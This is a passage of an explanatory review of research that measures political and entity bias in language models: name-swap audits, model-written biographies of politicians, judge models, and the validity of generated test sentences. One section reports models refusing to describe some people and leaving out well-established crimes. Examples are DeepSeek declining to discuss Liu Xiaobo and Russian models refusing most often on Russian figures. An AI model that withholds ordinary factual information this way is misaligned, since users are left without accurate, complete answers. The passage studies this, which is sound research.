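where H is entropy, as in the inconsistency measure. They used 122 kinds of question, with 50 real and 50 invented names for each. In the model they examined most closely, familiar names had lower scores, so the text had less influence on the answer. They illustrate the idea with "Harry hugged Voldemort". A model asked how friendly the two are will probably draw on what it knows of their feud, but for "Susie hugged Alia" it has only the hug to go on. The models were from the Pythia family, which is now old, and most of the questions were factual, so the result is a weak guide to how current models judge politicians.

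Whether a name should change the answer also depends on what the model has to decide. X's record is relevant to whether X did something wrong, but not to whether a journalist's sentence is favourable to X, which should be judged from the sentence itself. A model that uses X's reputation to judge the sentence will rate neutral coverage of unpopular politicians as hostile, and anyone who uses its output to study press bias will be measuring the politicians' reputations instead.

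A model could also decline to guess. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test, BBQ, that allows this. In one item, two people enter a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and one in a wheelchair, and the model is asked who could not understand the discussion. The correct answer is that there is not enough information. The 2026 audit's tasks for politicians have no such option, so when a sentence leaves doubt, the model still has to choose an answer, and the name is one of the few things it can use.

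### When the sentence fits only some people

A name can also make a sentence false. For the 2025 study, Elbouanani and colleagues rejected sentences that identified one person, such as one that called Christine Lagarde the director of the International Monetary Fund. Some sentences they accepted still don't fit everyone. One says that a man recommended that Mussolini and Hitler develop closer ties, and other names are substituted for Mussolini's. The sentence is at least possible with Stalin's name but absurd with Jacinda Ardern's, since she was born 35 years after Hitler died.

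A less obvious example is a prediction that the European Union's reputation on human rights would suffer because José Manuel Barroso, then president of the European Commission, planned to meet the Uzbek dictator Islam Karimov. The researchers kept it because many politicians could hold such a meeting. But a meeting between Karimov and Donald Trump would hardly damage the EU's reputation, because Trump does not represent the EU.

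If the task is to classify sentiment, the correct label should arguably stay the same, because the sentence criticises whoever is named. But a model that recognises the mismatch may treat the sentence as satire or a mistake, or assume that it refers to a different person with the same name. A change of label would then come from the model's knowledge rather than hostility. This may be uncommon in newer models, which accepted the text as true when Wang and Song gave celebrities' names to people such as a plumber in Winnipeg. However, those false texts were plausible, unlike a sentence about Ardern's dealings with Hitler.

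### When an accurate prior is still unfair

Most fairness tests don't cover when a difference is justified. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded a model for treating all groups alike. They built a set of questions, half of which have right answers that depend on the group. For example, military conscription in the United States has applied only to men. Their main measure, DiffAware, is the share of that half that a model answers correctly. A model that never distinguishes between groups scores 0 on DiffAware, though it would pass a name-swap test perfectly.

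A follow-up by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggests that models often treat everyone alike by default, even when they can recognise a relevant difference. The researchers had ten models decide whether the difference between the groups mattered before answering. This gave the best DiffAware score of five prompting methods in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. Some of the answers counted as right are contestable, such as the one on whether to make an effort to recruit more Black university teachers. Neither study tested named people, but a politician's office or record can also matter to a question, and a test that only uses sentences where it should not matter cannot detect a model that always ignores it.

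Acting on a prior can be unfair even when the prior is relevant and accurate. Suppose a social media platform removes any post that is at least 80% likely to be abusive. Two users write the same words about two different politicians, and those words are three times as likely to appear in an abusive post as in one that isn't. If half of all posts about the first politician are abusive, the probability for this post is 75% and it stays up. If 80% of posts about the second are abusive, the probability is 92% and the platform removes it. Both figures are correct, but the second user loses a post because of what other people write about that politician.

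Ignoring the name also does harm, because more abuse of the second politician stays online. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that moderation errors can censor some writers too often and leave some readers without enough protection. A platform could reduce the conflict between these harms by using the name to decide which posts a person should check first, and the wording alone to decide what to remove. This would not change existing practice much, since Wang and colleagues point out that moderators are usually deciding how far to escalate a case.

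Risk scoring is different because the prior comes from the person's own record. A bank deciding whether to lend to a company has good reason to consider its past. In their 2026 paper, Elbouanani and colleagues object to a system that is given a positive earnings report and still assigns a high regulatory risk because of the company's name. They are right if the system is meant to summarise the report, but if it is meant to estimate the company's risk, it should include the company's history, taken from a source that someone can check.

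A hidden prior is also easy to count twice. Suppose an analyst receives the 92% from the earlier example, thinks it reflects only the new report, and adjusts it for the politician's record. The odds go from 12 to 1 to 48 to 1, or 98%, although the evidence has not changed. The politician can't easily correct this, because nobody can see how much of the original figure came from the name. American courts generally exclude evidence of past misconduct offered only to suggest that a person acted in character, partly because jurors tend to give it too much weight.

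Accurate priors also go out of date. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the invariant model with the lowest error on its training data remains the best invariant model after the association between Z and the answer changes. A model that relies on the association has no such guarantee. Politicians may be acquitted, be convicted or change parties after a model's training ends, so a model that relies on their names may apply an outdated reputation.

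### Whether the audit's sentences settle the answer

Elbouanani and colleagues respond to much of this by saying that each template in the 2026 audit contains enough evidence to determine its label, so a model doesn't need to know anything about the person. If they are right, every effect of a name is a failure by the model to follow the text.

Judging by the paper's own examples, the assumption that a name should not change the answer holds better for some tasks than for others. The sentiment task is to identify the attitude a sentence expresses, and a name rarely adds anything to that. The misconduct task is to judge how serious an ethical concern is. One example describes undisclosed ties with firms that a policy affects, which is more serious for the finance minister who wrote the policy than for a backbencher who voted on it. The sentence does not mention the person's office, but the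 name often reveals it.

Leadership is also a matter of degree. In one example, X spends an afternoon listening to residents. This is good work, but whether it is "good" or "excellent" depends on what one expects of X. It is part of a mayor's job, while for a prime minister it might show unusual commitment or poor use of time. In both tasks, a model could defensibly change its label because of the name.

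In the policy-intent task, models have to identify the "underlying intent" of a policy, which no sentence can fully reveal. Motives are often mixed, and a politician's record is ordinary evidence about them. Still, most of these templates seem to be clear, since the models were most accurate on this task. The far right's low scores here are therefore better evidence of a real fault than similar scores for leadership would be.

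The researchers could test their claim with data they already have, because they also ran the models with X left in the sentence. Those runs show how confident each model is without a name. If names had an effect only on templates where the model was unsure, the audit would mainly measure how models fill gaps in the evidence. If names also changed answers where the model had been confident, the names would be overriding the text.

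### What "bias" means for the person named

The 2026 paper starts from a common definition of bias as a disproportionate weight for or against something, usually in an inaccurate or unfair way. Entity bias is much easier to measure, but its definition leaves out inaccuracy and unfairness. Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss construct validity, writing that the differences may reflect "world-knowledge-like priors rather than normative unfairness". They also warn against using the scores to justify discrimination in risk scoring or content moderation.

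The audit compares each name with the average of all the names, not with the right answer, so Trump's score of −0.87 does not mean that the models were wrong about him. A model that rated sentences about him correctly but rated most other politicians slightly too positively would still give him a negative score. The same applies to Ardern's positive score. To find out whether a name leads to mistakes, researchers have to compare the answers with the intended labels.

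### What happens to accuracy

Elbouanani and colleagues made this comparison with the F1 score. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct, and recall is the share of sentences with that label that the model finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 of about 0.69. Researchers usually average F1 over all the labels.

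Accuracy was lower for politicians whose bias scores were far from average, whether positive or negative. Alexei Navalny, whose bias score was among the most positive, had an F1 about 0.03 below average. Ardern and Hillary Clinton were in the lowest quarter for accuracy in more than 45% of the combinations tested, and so were Trump and Nicolás Maduro. If names made no difference, each would be there about 25% of the time. The highest F1 for any politician was only 0.007 above average.

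This is roughly what the design would produce. Since the labels are balanced, a model that leans towards favourable answers makes mistakes on the critical sentences, and one that leans the other way makes them on the complimentary ones. These mistakes don't show that the models' beliefs about Navalny or Trump are false, because the intended labels don't depend on who the person is. In real news, a politician with many scandals appears in more critical sentences, so a model that used the name might score higher.

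For most politicians the effect on accuracy was very small. Even Navalny's 0.03 is minor compared with the models' other errors, since their average F1 on the four tasks was only about 0.66. The form of the prompt mattered far more: the models averaged 0.61 with worded labels and no examples, and 0.77 with numbered labels and examples. Anyone who wants fewer wrong labels should improve the prompt before worrying about names.

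A small effect can still matter if the errors all go the same way. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of articles, but a consistent bias towards favourable labels does not. Three extra mistakes per hundred articles would be hard to notice when checking articles one at a time, yet could change a ranking of politicians by how favourably the press covers them.

The researchers also replaced the name of each person, country or company with X, which did not significantly change accuracy. Most names were so close to average that removing them could hardly have changed the overall figure. But the model then receives the same sentence for every politician, so their labels can no longer differ. Where the text should determine the answer, as in classifying the tone of news coverage, this removes the unequal treatment without measurably reducing accuracy.

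Hiding names works less well in real articles, which often mention a person's office, party or past. Garg and colleagues point out that a model can still discriminate through such clues. Hiding every name would also erase the difference between "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi". A press-monitoring system could avoid that by hiding only the name of the person whose coverage it is measuring.

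## Having the tested model write about the person

People who want to learn about a politician from a chatbot usually ask who the politician is, rather than give it a sentence to classify. The chatbot's choice of facts and words can leave a good or bad impression. In a second family of tests, researchers therefore ask the tested model to write about a named person, and they grade the text. They don't have to invent an accusation for the prompt, although the model can still make false statements of its own.

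### Asking 19 models about 3,991 people

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, ran such a test on 19 models from eight countries. They took the names from Pantheon, a database of almost 89,000 notable people built from Wikipedia. They considered only people who were born after 1850, had not died before 1920 and had a Wikipedia article in all six official languages of the United Nations. They kept every activist, political scientist and diplomat who met these conditions, but set a modest popularity threshold for politicians and soldiers and a much higher one for most other occupations. The final 3,991 names still include some people with little connection to politics, such as the Belgian footballer Romelu Lukaku.

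In the first stage, the researchers give the model only a request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", in one of the languages it supports. In the second, they open a new conversation with the same model, show it the description and say that "someone" wrote it. They ask what the writer probably thinks of Snowden, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive", and convert the answer to a score from 0 to 1. In their example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor who leaked documents about mass surveillance, as a hero to some and a traitor to others. It then rated its own description "neutral".

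The researchers chose this procedure after trying alternatives on 200 people. The models often refused when asked for a moral evaluation of the person, but they were much more likely to rate the text when told that someone else had written it.

GPT-4o then compared each description with the opening of the person's Wikipedia article and decided whether the two were "vaguely" about the same person. This reveals mistaken identity, which a sentence test can't do because the model's answers don't show which person it is describing. The Chinese model Baichuan, for instance, described Dmitry Pavlov as a physiologist known for his work with dogs, evidently confusing him with Ivan Pavlov. The check removed 14.3% of the 307,307 responses, including refusals, and 257,417 remained after smaller exclusions. The check did not test accuracy. Its instructions allowed years and places to differ, and a description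 of the right person with an invented criminal conviction would probably have passed.

The researchers had GPT-4 read each person's English Wikipedia summary and assign tags from a list of 61, such as support for the European Union or involvement in corruption. They averaged the scores by tag for each combination of model and language. The combinations differed mainly along a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Prompts in English, French and Spanish produced results nearer the progressive end.

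The results also varied with the model's country of origin. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Among the American models, Google's Gemini favoured people tagged for equality and the environment, while xAI's Grok favoured those tagged for national sovereignty and central authority.

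The researchers did not try to identify what caused the patterns, which the tags may have influenced. They acknowledge that using English Wikipedia could give a Western slant to a label such as "involved in corruption". The study has since appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*. Its co-author Tijl De Bie told Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that the effects may be fairly small in isolation but could matter given how widely people use these models.

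### Comparing left and right

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) used a shorter list of 290 names to compare how models write about people on the left and right. The list includes American presidents, senators, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, and the leaders of other Western countries. For each name, a model received 15 prompts drawn at random from a set of neutral requests, such as one for the most important facts about the person. Each model therefore wrote 4,350 texts. GPT-4o-mini labelled each text negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1) towards the person.

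The 20 conversational models tended to write more positively about people left of centre than about people right of centre, as in the sentence tests. Six base models showed a much smaller gap in the same direction. Rozado also included two models given extra training on politically slanted text, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT. Each wrote more positively about the side it was meant to favour, so the method can detect a strong bias in either direction. It is harder to say whether the method places the neutral point correctly.

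The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published Rozado's report, which also ranks the conversational models by bias. The ranking combines the results about public figures with three other measures: similarity to the language of each party in Congress, the slant of policy recommendations and answers to political questionnaires. Grok ranked as the second least biased and two versions of Gemini as the most biased. Buyl and colleagues also found Gemini and Grok at opposite ends of the range.

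The two studies got different results for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Rozado ranked it 17th of 20, close to Gemini, whereas Buyl and colleagues found it similar to Grok. These results do not directly contradict each other, because only one of Rozado's four measures concerns people and the studies tested different versions of Gemini. But whether one company's model is found to be more biased than another's depends on the test.

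### The people really are different

A description of a person has no single right score, unlike a test sentence, which comes with an intended label. All the models Buyl and colleagues tested rated their own descriptions of Nicholas Winton "very positive", as one would expect, since he helped rescue hundreds of children from Czechoslovakia before the Second World War. An accurate account of Richard Nixon has to mention Watergate. A difference between two people's scores may therefore come from the model or from what the two people did.

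Buyl and colleagues dealt with this by comparing different models' descriptions of the same person. Suppose that a model's score for a person is the sum of two parts:

score(model, person) = L(person) + B(model, person)

L is the score that a fair account of the person's life would get, and B is whatever the model adds or takes away. Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels L and leaves only the difference in B. This shows that the models disagree, but not which of them is fair. The researchers accept this limit and say that their results should not be read as an accusation of bias, because people with different values will never agree on what counts as neutral.

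They also found that models gave higher ratings in Arabic and Chinese than in Russian. The researchers did not correct for this by subtracting each language's average, because that would make the models appear to disagree about Winton, whom every model gave the highest possible rating. Instead, they concentrated on the largest differences between groups of models and on the averages for each tag.

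Rozado compares different people within one model, so L does not cancel out. If the right-wing figures on his list had been involved in more scandals than the left-wing ones, even a fair model would show a gap. Comparing the size of this gap across models is more informative. Suppose one model averages +0.5 for the left-wing figures and +0.1 for the right-wing ones, while another averages +0.4 and +0.3 for the same people. Neither gap proves bias, but the people's lives cannot explain why the gap is 0.4 in the first model and 0.1 in the second.

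Rozado's best evidence is therefore that conversational models had a wider gap than base models on the same 290 people. This suggests that the later stages of training added to the bias. But he also notes that base models often write incoherently, which could make any real gap in their output look smaller.

Another solution is to ask a question to which the person is the answer. In an early study, *Evaluating LLMs for gender disparities in notable persons*, Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 who had won particular Nobel Prizes and Oscars and who had founded particular companies. These questions have right answers, so the researchers could count errors and refusals separately for men and women. GPT-3.5's results differed between the sexes. GPT-4 was more accurate, but differences remained, especially in how often it declined to answer. Both models are now obsolete.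 The method also tests only whether a model can recall someone's name, not how it portrays them.

### When the model won't describe someone

A refusal has no sentiment to grade, so Buyl and colleagues left refusals out of their scores. Some of the same researchers then studied the refusals in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They used the descriptions of 2,371 people in directly political occupations and left out the smallest models, which often fail to recognise a name. Of the 156,486 responses, 3.3% were refusals.

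The researchers sorted the refusals by their likely cause. Some were errors from the service or identical messages given for many different people, which suggests that a separate filter blocked the answer. The remaining refusals varied in wording and probably came from the model itself. Some of these only reported a lack of information about the person, as when Mistral's model failed to describe "Clara Petei", a misspelling of Clara Petacci, Mussolini's mistress.

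Several models refused most often when asked about people from their own country. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often for people born in Russia, and more often in Russian than in English. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often for people born in China, and DeepSeek would not discuss Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Gemini, with the safety filters that ordinary users get, refused most often for people from the United States and other developed countries.

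These refusals affect the sentiment scores in a way that is hard to correct. If DeepSeek refuses to describe Liu, its average score for Chinese dissidents covers only those it does describe. Leaving him out makes the model look fairer than it is if its description would have been harsh, but a filter might equally have blocked a favourable one. Researchers who run such tests should therefore publish the refusal rate for each group beside its average score.

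A model can also answer but leave out something important. To check for this, the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash record whether each description mentioned the person's contributions or harm to human rights and development goals, or any involvement in international crimes. The researchers counted an omission when a description left out something that at least 80% of the models mentioned. For 9% of 310 people born in developed countries outside the United States, GPT-4o's English description left out a crime on which the other models agreed.

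Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left things out. The evidence on omissions is weaker than the evidence on refusals. Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude had high omission rates, but they also wrote shorter answers, which have less room for detail. Most of the models used to decide what an answer should include were Western, so the method may exaggerate omissions by non-Western models. The models also agreed on a crime for only 9 of the 57 people born in China, too few to say much about how any one model treats these people.

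### The model that grades the writing

Thousands of descriptions are too many for people to read, so a judge model usually grades them. This is much like classifying a sentence about a politician, and in the name-swap tests, changing the name could change a model's answer. The bias being tested may therefore affect the score twice, first through the description and again through the judge's grading.

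In the study by Buyl and colleagues, each model rated its own descriptions. The researchers intended the score to reflect both how a model writes about a person and how it rates the text, but the two cannot be separated. A model that writes flattering text about a politician and rates flattery as neutral will rate its own text "neutral", which hides the bias. The German model Teuken gave unusually many "very negative" ratings, and it is impossible to tell from the scores whether its descriptions were harsh or only its ratings. The researchers used OpenAI models for the checks on identity and format, where they considered the risk of bias negligible because the models did not have to judge the person.

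Rozado used GPT-4o-mini to rate every text. Using a single judge makes the models easier to compare, but any bias it has against right-wing names widens every gap between left and right. The parliamentary study that swapped party names did find GPT-4o-mini consistently more negative towards right-wing parties. Rozado checked his measure of partisan language against outside ratings of news outlets, but does not report comparing the sentiment labels with people's judgments.

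Hiding the name from the judge wouldn't help much, since a text about a contractor who leaked intelligence documents and fled to Russia is obviously about Snowden. It would help more to have several models rate every description and people rate a sample. The texts from both studies are public, so other researchers could do this without running the tests again.

### Tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies that make language models now run similar tests of political bias, mostly about issues rather than people. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five per topic, worded from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The published examples refer to groups such as conservatives but name no individual. OpenAI does not say whether people or a model wrote the questions.

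GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looked for five faults, including presenting a political opinion as the model's own and covering one side more fully than the other. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Strongly worded liberal questions produced the most bias. OpenAI checked the grader on reference answers it had prepared as examples of objectivity, and these also scored above zero.

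Anthropic compares answers to opposing requests, such as one about Democratic health policy and one about Republican health policy. The test in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) has 1,350 such pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model had helped equally well with both requests in each pair:

| Tested model | Pairs judged even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
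| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude graded itself and its competitors, though it did not rank itself first. Anthropic also had other models grade a sample. GPT-5 agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs, while agreement in a similar exercise with human graders was only 85%. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Claude was more likely than GPT-5 to mark a pair down when both answers were helpful but one was clearer or more persuasive.

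High agreement shows that the grading is consistent, but two models trained on similar text can share a bias. Claude's and GPT-5's scores for the tested models had a correlation of 0.86. Much of that correlation could come from Llama 4, which scored far below the rest, so it is weak evidence for the order of the top four.

Anthropic's announcement does not say who wrote the prompts or whether any of them name real people, but the prompts are public. The company has continued to use the test, and its *Election safeguards update* gives scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

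One newer test of this kind does name politicians. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 pairs of subjects from opposite sides of American and Western politics, including Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and asks models to argue for and against each subject. Its sentiment consistency score measures whether the two sides get the same tone and framing. Its helpfulness consistency score measures how fully the model answers, so a model can't score well by hedging about everyone.

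The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to improve on both. During training, Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the model's answers with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example and gave the highest reward for a balanced position between them. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to grade the final results so that the judge would differ from the one used in training.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
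|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

By contrast, GPT-5.5 scored 90% on Anthropic's prompts, and Qwen3-14B scored 82% even before training. So a model can help both sides about equally but write about them in different tones.

Changing the judge does not remove all the circularity, because Gemini also wrote the left-leaning and right-leaning examples. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that any slant in these would shift the position that the training rewards as balanced. Comparing pairs of people is also difficult, again because their lives differ. A fair critic of Reagan would discuss the Iran-Contra affair and a fair critic of Obama would discuss drone strikes, and the two fair texts might not be equally harsh. The overall scores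 combine these pairs with pairs of abstract ideas, such as socialism and capitalism, so they do not show how evenly a model treats individual politicians.

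## Do generated sentences give the same result as human-written ones?

The 2026 audit's findings apply to real news and posts only if the tested models respond to a name in a generated sentence much as they would in a human-written one. Elbouanani and colleagues compared the two kinds of sentence using four collections of human-written text. Names that scored high on one kind usually scored high on the other, and the researchers conclude that generated text is a reliable substitute. The comparison supports this conclusion for average sentiment towards politicians, but it did not check many of the audit's other findings.

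### How the researchers made the comparison

Of the four collections, MAD-TSC consists of news sentences, P-Stance of political tweets, FinEntity of financial news and LIAR of statements that fact-checkers have rated. The researchers used MAD-TSC twice, once with politicians' names and once with party names.

The researchers first replaced the name in each human-written sentence with X. If a sentence still contained a clue, such as a gender, a place or a specific policy, GPT-5.1 rewrote it to remove the clue. GPT-5.1 then generated a second set of sentences for the same task, using the main audit's method. The researchers put the same names into both sets, calculated each name's average normalised score on each set, and measured the Pearson correlation between the two lists of scores. The correlation is 1 if plotting one list against the other gives a straight rising line, and 0 if there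 is no linear trend.

The generated sentences are not paraphrases of the human-written ones. In the paper's example from FinEntity, the human-written sentence is about a 0.20% rise in X's shares after good results and a weaker forecast, while the generated one is about X's defences against hackers.

The published correlations cover seven of the sixteen models in three languages, which gives 21 for each row of this table and 105 in all:

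| Human-written text | Names inserted | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest | Number below 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD-TSC (news) | politicians | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 3 |
| MAD-TSC (news) | parties | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1 |
| P-Stance (tweets) | politicians | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1 |
| FinEntity (finance) | companies | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 5 |
| LIAR (fact-checked statements) | news sources | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 8 |

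Of the 105 correlations, 87 are 0.80 or higher. The lowest two are 0.57, for Cohere's Aya-Expanse on LIAR in English, and 0.59, for Mistral's model on P-Stance in Chinese. A correlation of 0.88 means the scores on human-written text account for about 77% (0.88²) of the variation in the scores on generated text.

Every model received the same sentences, so these are not 105 separate confirmations. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of how translation affects bias scores, shows how using the same items for every model can mislead. Translating its English test items into German and back changed the models' scores by a median of only 0.002. On a subset of 92 items, the median change was 0.030, because the chance selection of items had moved all the models' scores together.

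The researchers used DeepL to translate their input sentences, so the "human-written" sentences in Russian and Chinese were presumably machine-translated. Translation doesn't seem to explain the agreement between results from generated and human-written sentences, since the average correlation was nearly as high in English (0.84) as in the other two languages (0.87).

### What a correlation leaves out

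A correlation shows whether two lists follow the same pattern, but not whether the numbers in them are the same size. Suppose a model gives four politicians these scores:

| Politician | Score on human-written text | Score on generated text |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| B | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| C | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| D | −0.8 | −0.4 |

The correlation is exactly 1, although every score in the second list is half the corresponding score in the first. Anyone who used the generated text to estimate the gap between A and D would get 0.8 instead of 1.6. The slope of the line through the points would reveal the problem:

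slope = correlation × (spread of generated scores / spread of human-written scores)

Here the slope is 1 × 0.5, or 0.5. *Lost in Translation* reports a slope as well as its measure of agreement, while Elbouanani and colleagues report only the correlation.

To find out whether generated text produces as much bias as real text, the researchers would have to compare the expected scores before dividing them by each template's spread. The division hides how large the effects are, so even a slope would not be enough in their case.

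The size of the measured bias may well differ. The audit understates the bias in real text if GPT-5.1's sentences are easier than real ones, as the machine-written questions in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* were, and overstates it if they are more ambiguous. The correlations could be equally high either way.

A few names with extreme scores can also produce much of a correlation. Suppose that 97 of 100 politicians have scores with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that their scores on generated and human-written text are unrelated. The other three score −0.8 on both. The overall correlation would be about 0.66, even though the generated-text scores don't predict the human-written ones for the 97. The audit's list includes such extremes, most notably Donald Trump and Silvio Berlusconi. Repeating the calculation without them, or correlating the names' ranks instead of their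 scores, would show how much they affect the result.

Chance has the opposite effect and makes the agreement look weaker than it is. Every average includes some noise from the particular sentences in the set, so even two sets of human-written sentences would not correlate perfectly. The usual formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets, meaning how well each would correlate with another set of the same kind. If both are 0.9, two equivalent sets will correlate at only 0.9, and a result of 0.88 is nearly perfect. The researchers could estimate the reliability by splitting the human-written sentences into two random halves and correlating those.

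Noise may explain some of the weaker results. If names have little consistent effect on a model, chance makes up more of each score. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 gave politicians scores close to zero in the main audit, and its correlations for politicians in news were only 0.71 in English and 0.79 in Russian.

### How separate the two sets of sentences were

GPT-5.1 wrote all the generated sentences and also rewrote human-written ones that contained clues about the original person. If it changed many of these heavily, the researchers were partly comparing GPT-5.1's writing with itself.

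*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of how test design affects measured bias, reworded its instructions in 54 ways to check whether its results depended on the prompt. It left the test sentences unchanged because a language model might add "model-specific biases" if it paraphrased them.

The paper's examples suggest at least some sentences kept their human style. The tweet from P-Stance complains about a poll, refers to "caucusgoers" and ends with a call to keep pushing supporters. It reads like a tweet and still fits only an American candidate. A simple check would be to repeat the correlation using only the sentences that GPT-5.1 did not rewrite.

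The generated sentences may also contain material from the originals. The faulty sentence that mentions "Corriere della" comes from the set made to match MAD-TSC, and the one that begins "Real Democrats" comes from the set for P-Stance. The example for LIAR cites the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A generator using general political vocabulary would be unlikely to produce the incomplete name of an Italian newspaper. The researchers most likely drew the keywords for these sentences from the human-written collections, although they do not say where they got them.

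Shared vocabulary makes agreement between the two sets of sentences more likely, which limits what that agreement proves. But it can also help separate the effect of the writer from that of the topic. If the human-written sentences were about Italian politics and the generated ones about farming, a low correlation might reflect the topic rather than the writer. The sentences in the comparison also contain real-world references that the main audit did not allow, so they differ somewhat from the text that the audit's findings are based on.

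The main audit has 1,050 sentiment templates about politicians, and MAD-TSC has news sentences for the same task. The researchers could test the audit's templates directly, without generating new sentences, by correlating the scores from these two sets.

### Which findings the comparison supports

Elbouanani and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their sentences don't sound like real ones. They reply that the method's validity is established by the correlations, "not by the stylistic similarity of the sentences". This is reasonable, because a test item doesn't have to resemble everyday text to predict how a model behaves on it.

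Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, object that researchers mostly judge generated data by the results it produces. They recommend also examining the data itself, for instance for validity, diversity and likeness to real data. Much of their concern is with data for training models, but the advice also applies to test sentences, as the "Corriere della" example shows. That sentence nearly states its own label, yet it comes from a set whose scores correlated well with those from real news. A set can therefore produce a high correlation even if some of its sentences are bad, and the correlation does not show how many are.

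The narrow range of tasks is a more serious limit. For politicians, the comparison covered sentiment in news and stance in tweets, which are closely related. It did not cover leadership, ethical misconduct or policy intent, which provide three of the four scores in each politician's overall result. The audit's results for the far right differ between policy intent and leadership, so agreement on sentiment may not carry over to the other tasks. The all-female top ten for leadership is also untested on human-written sentences. None of the four collections covers countries.

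Researchers could extend the comparison without much difficulty. They could collect a few hundred news sentences about politicians' leadership or alleged misconduct, have several people label them with the names hidden, and keep those that everyone labeled the same way. Misconduct would be the most useful topic to start with, because real reports of it usually include specific offices, sums of money and institutions, which GPT-5.1's sentences leave out.

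The existing data could also show how much the task matters. If sentiment scores from human-written news correlated almost as strongly with leadership scores from generated sentences as with sentiment scores from them, each name would seem to affect the models' scores in a similar way whatever the task. The 0.88 correlation for sentiment would then be weak evidence that GPT-5.1 had written good sentiment sentences. If the correlation across tasks were much lower, the 0.88 would be stronger evidence than it is now.

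The published correlations also leave out all five Qwen3 models, the newest in the audit, including Qwen3-14B, which had some of the strongest biases. The seven models included come from four companies and range from 7 to 72 billion parameters, so the agreement is not limited to one company's models or to one size.

### How much the wording matters

Elbouanani and colleagues infer from the correlations that bias depends on what a model associates with a name and a task, "rather than surface wording". Research on older models suggests that wording may matter more than they conclude.

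In one experiment, Seshadri and colleagues measured the share of positive traits that a language model linked more strongly with men than with women. With the template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", the share was 21.74%. Changing "is" to "was" raised it to 66.52%, and changing "is" to "can be described as" lowered it to 6.09%. The wording with "was" would suggest a strong bias towards men, and the wording with "can be described as" would suggest a strong bias towards women.

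Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, found that rewording could also change which model looked fairer. One of their tests checked whether a model would wrongly infer "The man bought a bagel" from "The doctor bought a bagel". Making the verbs negative, as in "did not buy", cut one model's bias score from 41.64 to 13.40 and reversed its position relative to another model. In a second test, they added harmless details, such as an engineer having just returned from the beach. The same change could raise one model's measured bias and lower another's.

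Those experiments used a few templates and models that are now obsolete, but wording affects newer models too. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), a small edit to the prompt reduced the score of Google's Flan-T5-xxl on one gender test from 0.80 to 0.19. Rewording can also affect whether a model answers. In *Seeing Is Locating*, GPT-6 Luna declined to rate the intelligence of people at given coordinates in 10% of cases under the original prompt and in 61% when the researchers reversed the rating scale.

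*BiAxisBias* (2026) helps reconcile these results with the audit's high correlations. The researchers asked eight models about a set of statements, using five equivalent wordings of the question. For 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement, the answer changed at least once. Some of this was randomness. In a matched comparison, using three different wordings changed 10.5% of the answers, while asking the same question three times changed 6.3%. Each model's overall score varied by between 5 and 14 percentage points across the five wordings. The ranking of the models stayed mostly the same, and most of the changes were in the middle.

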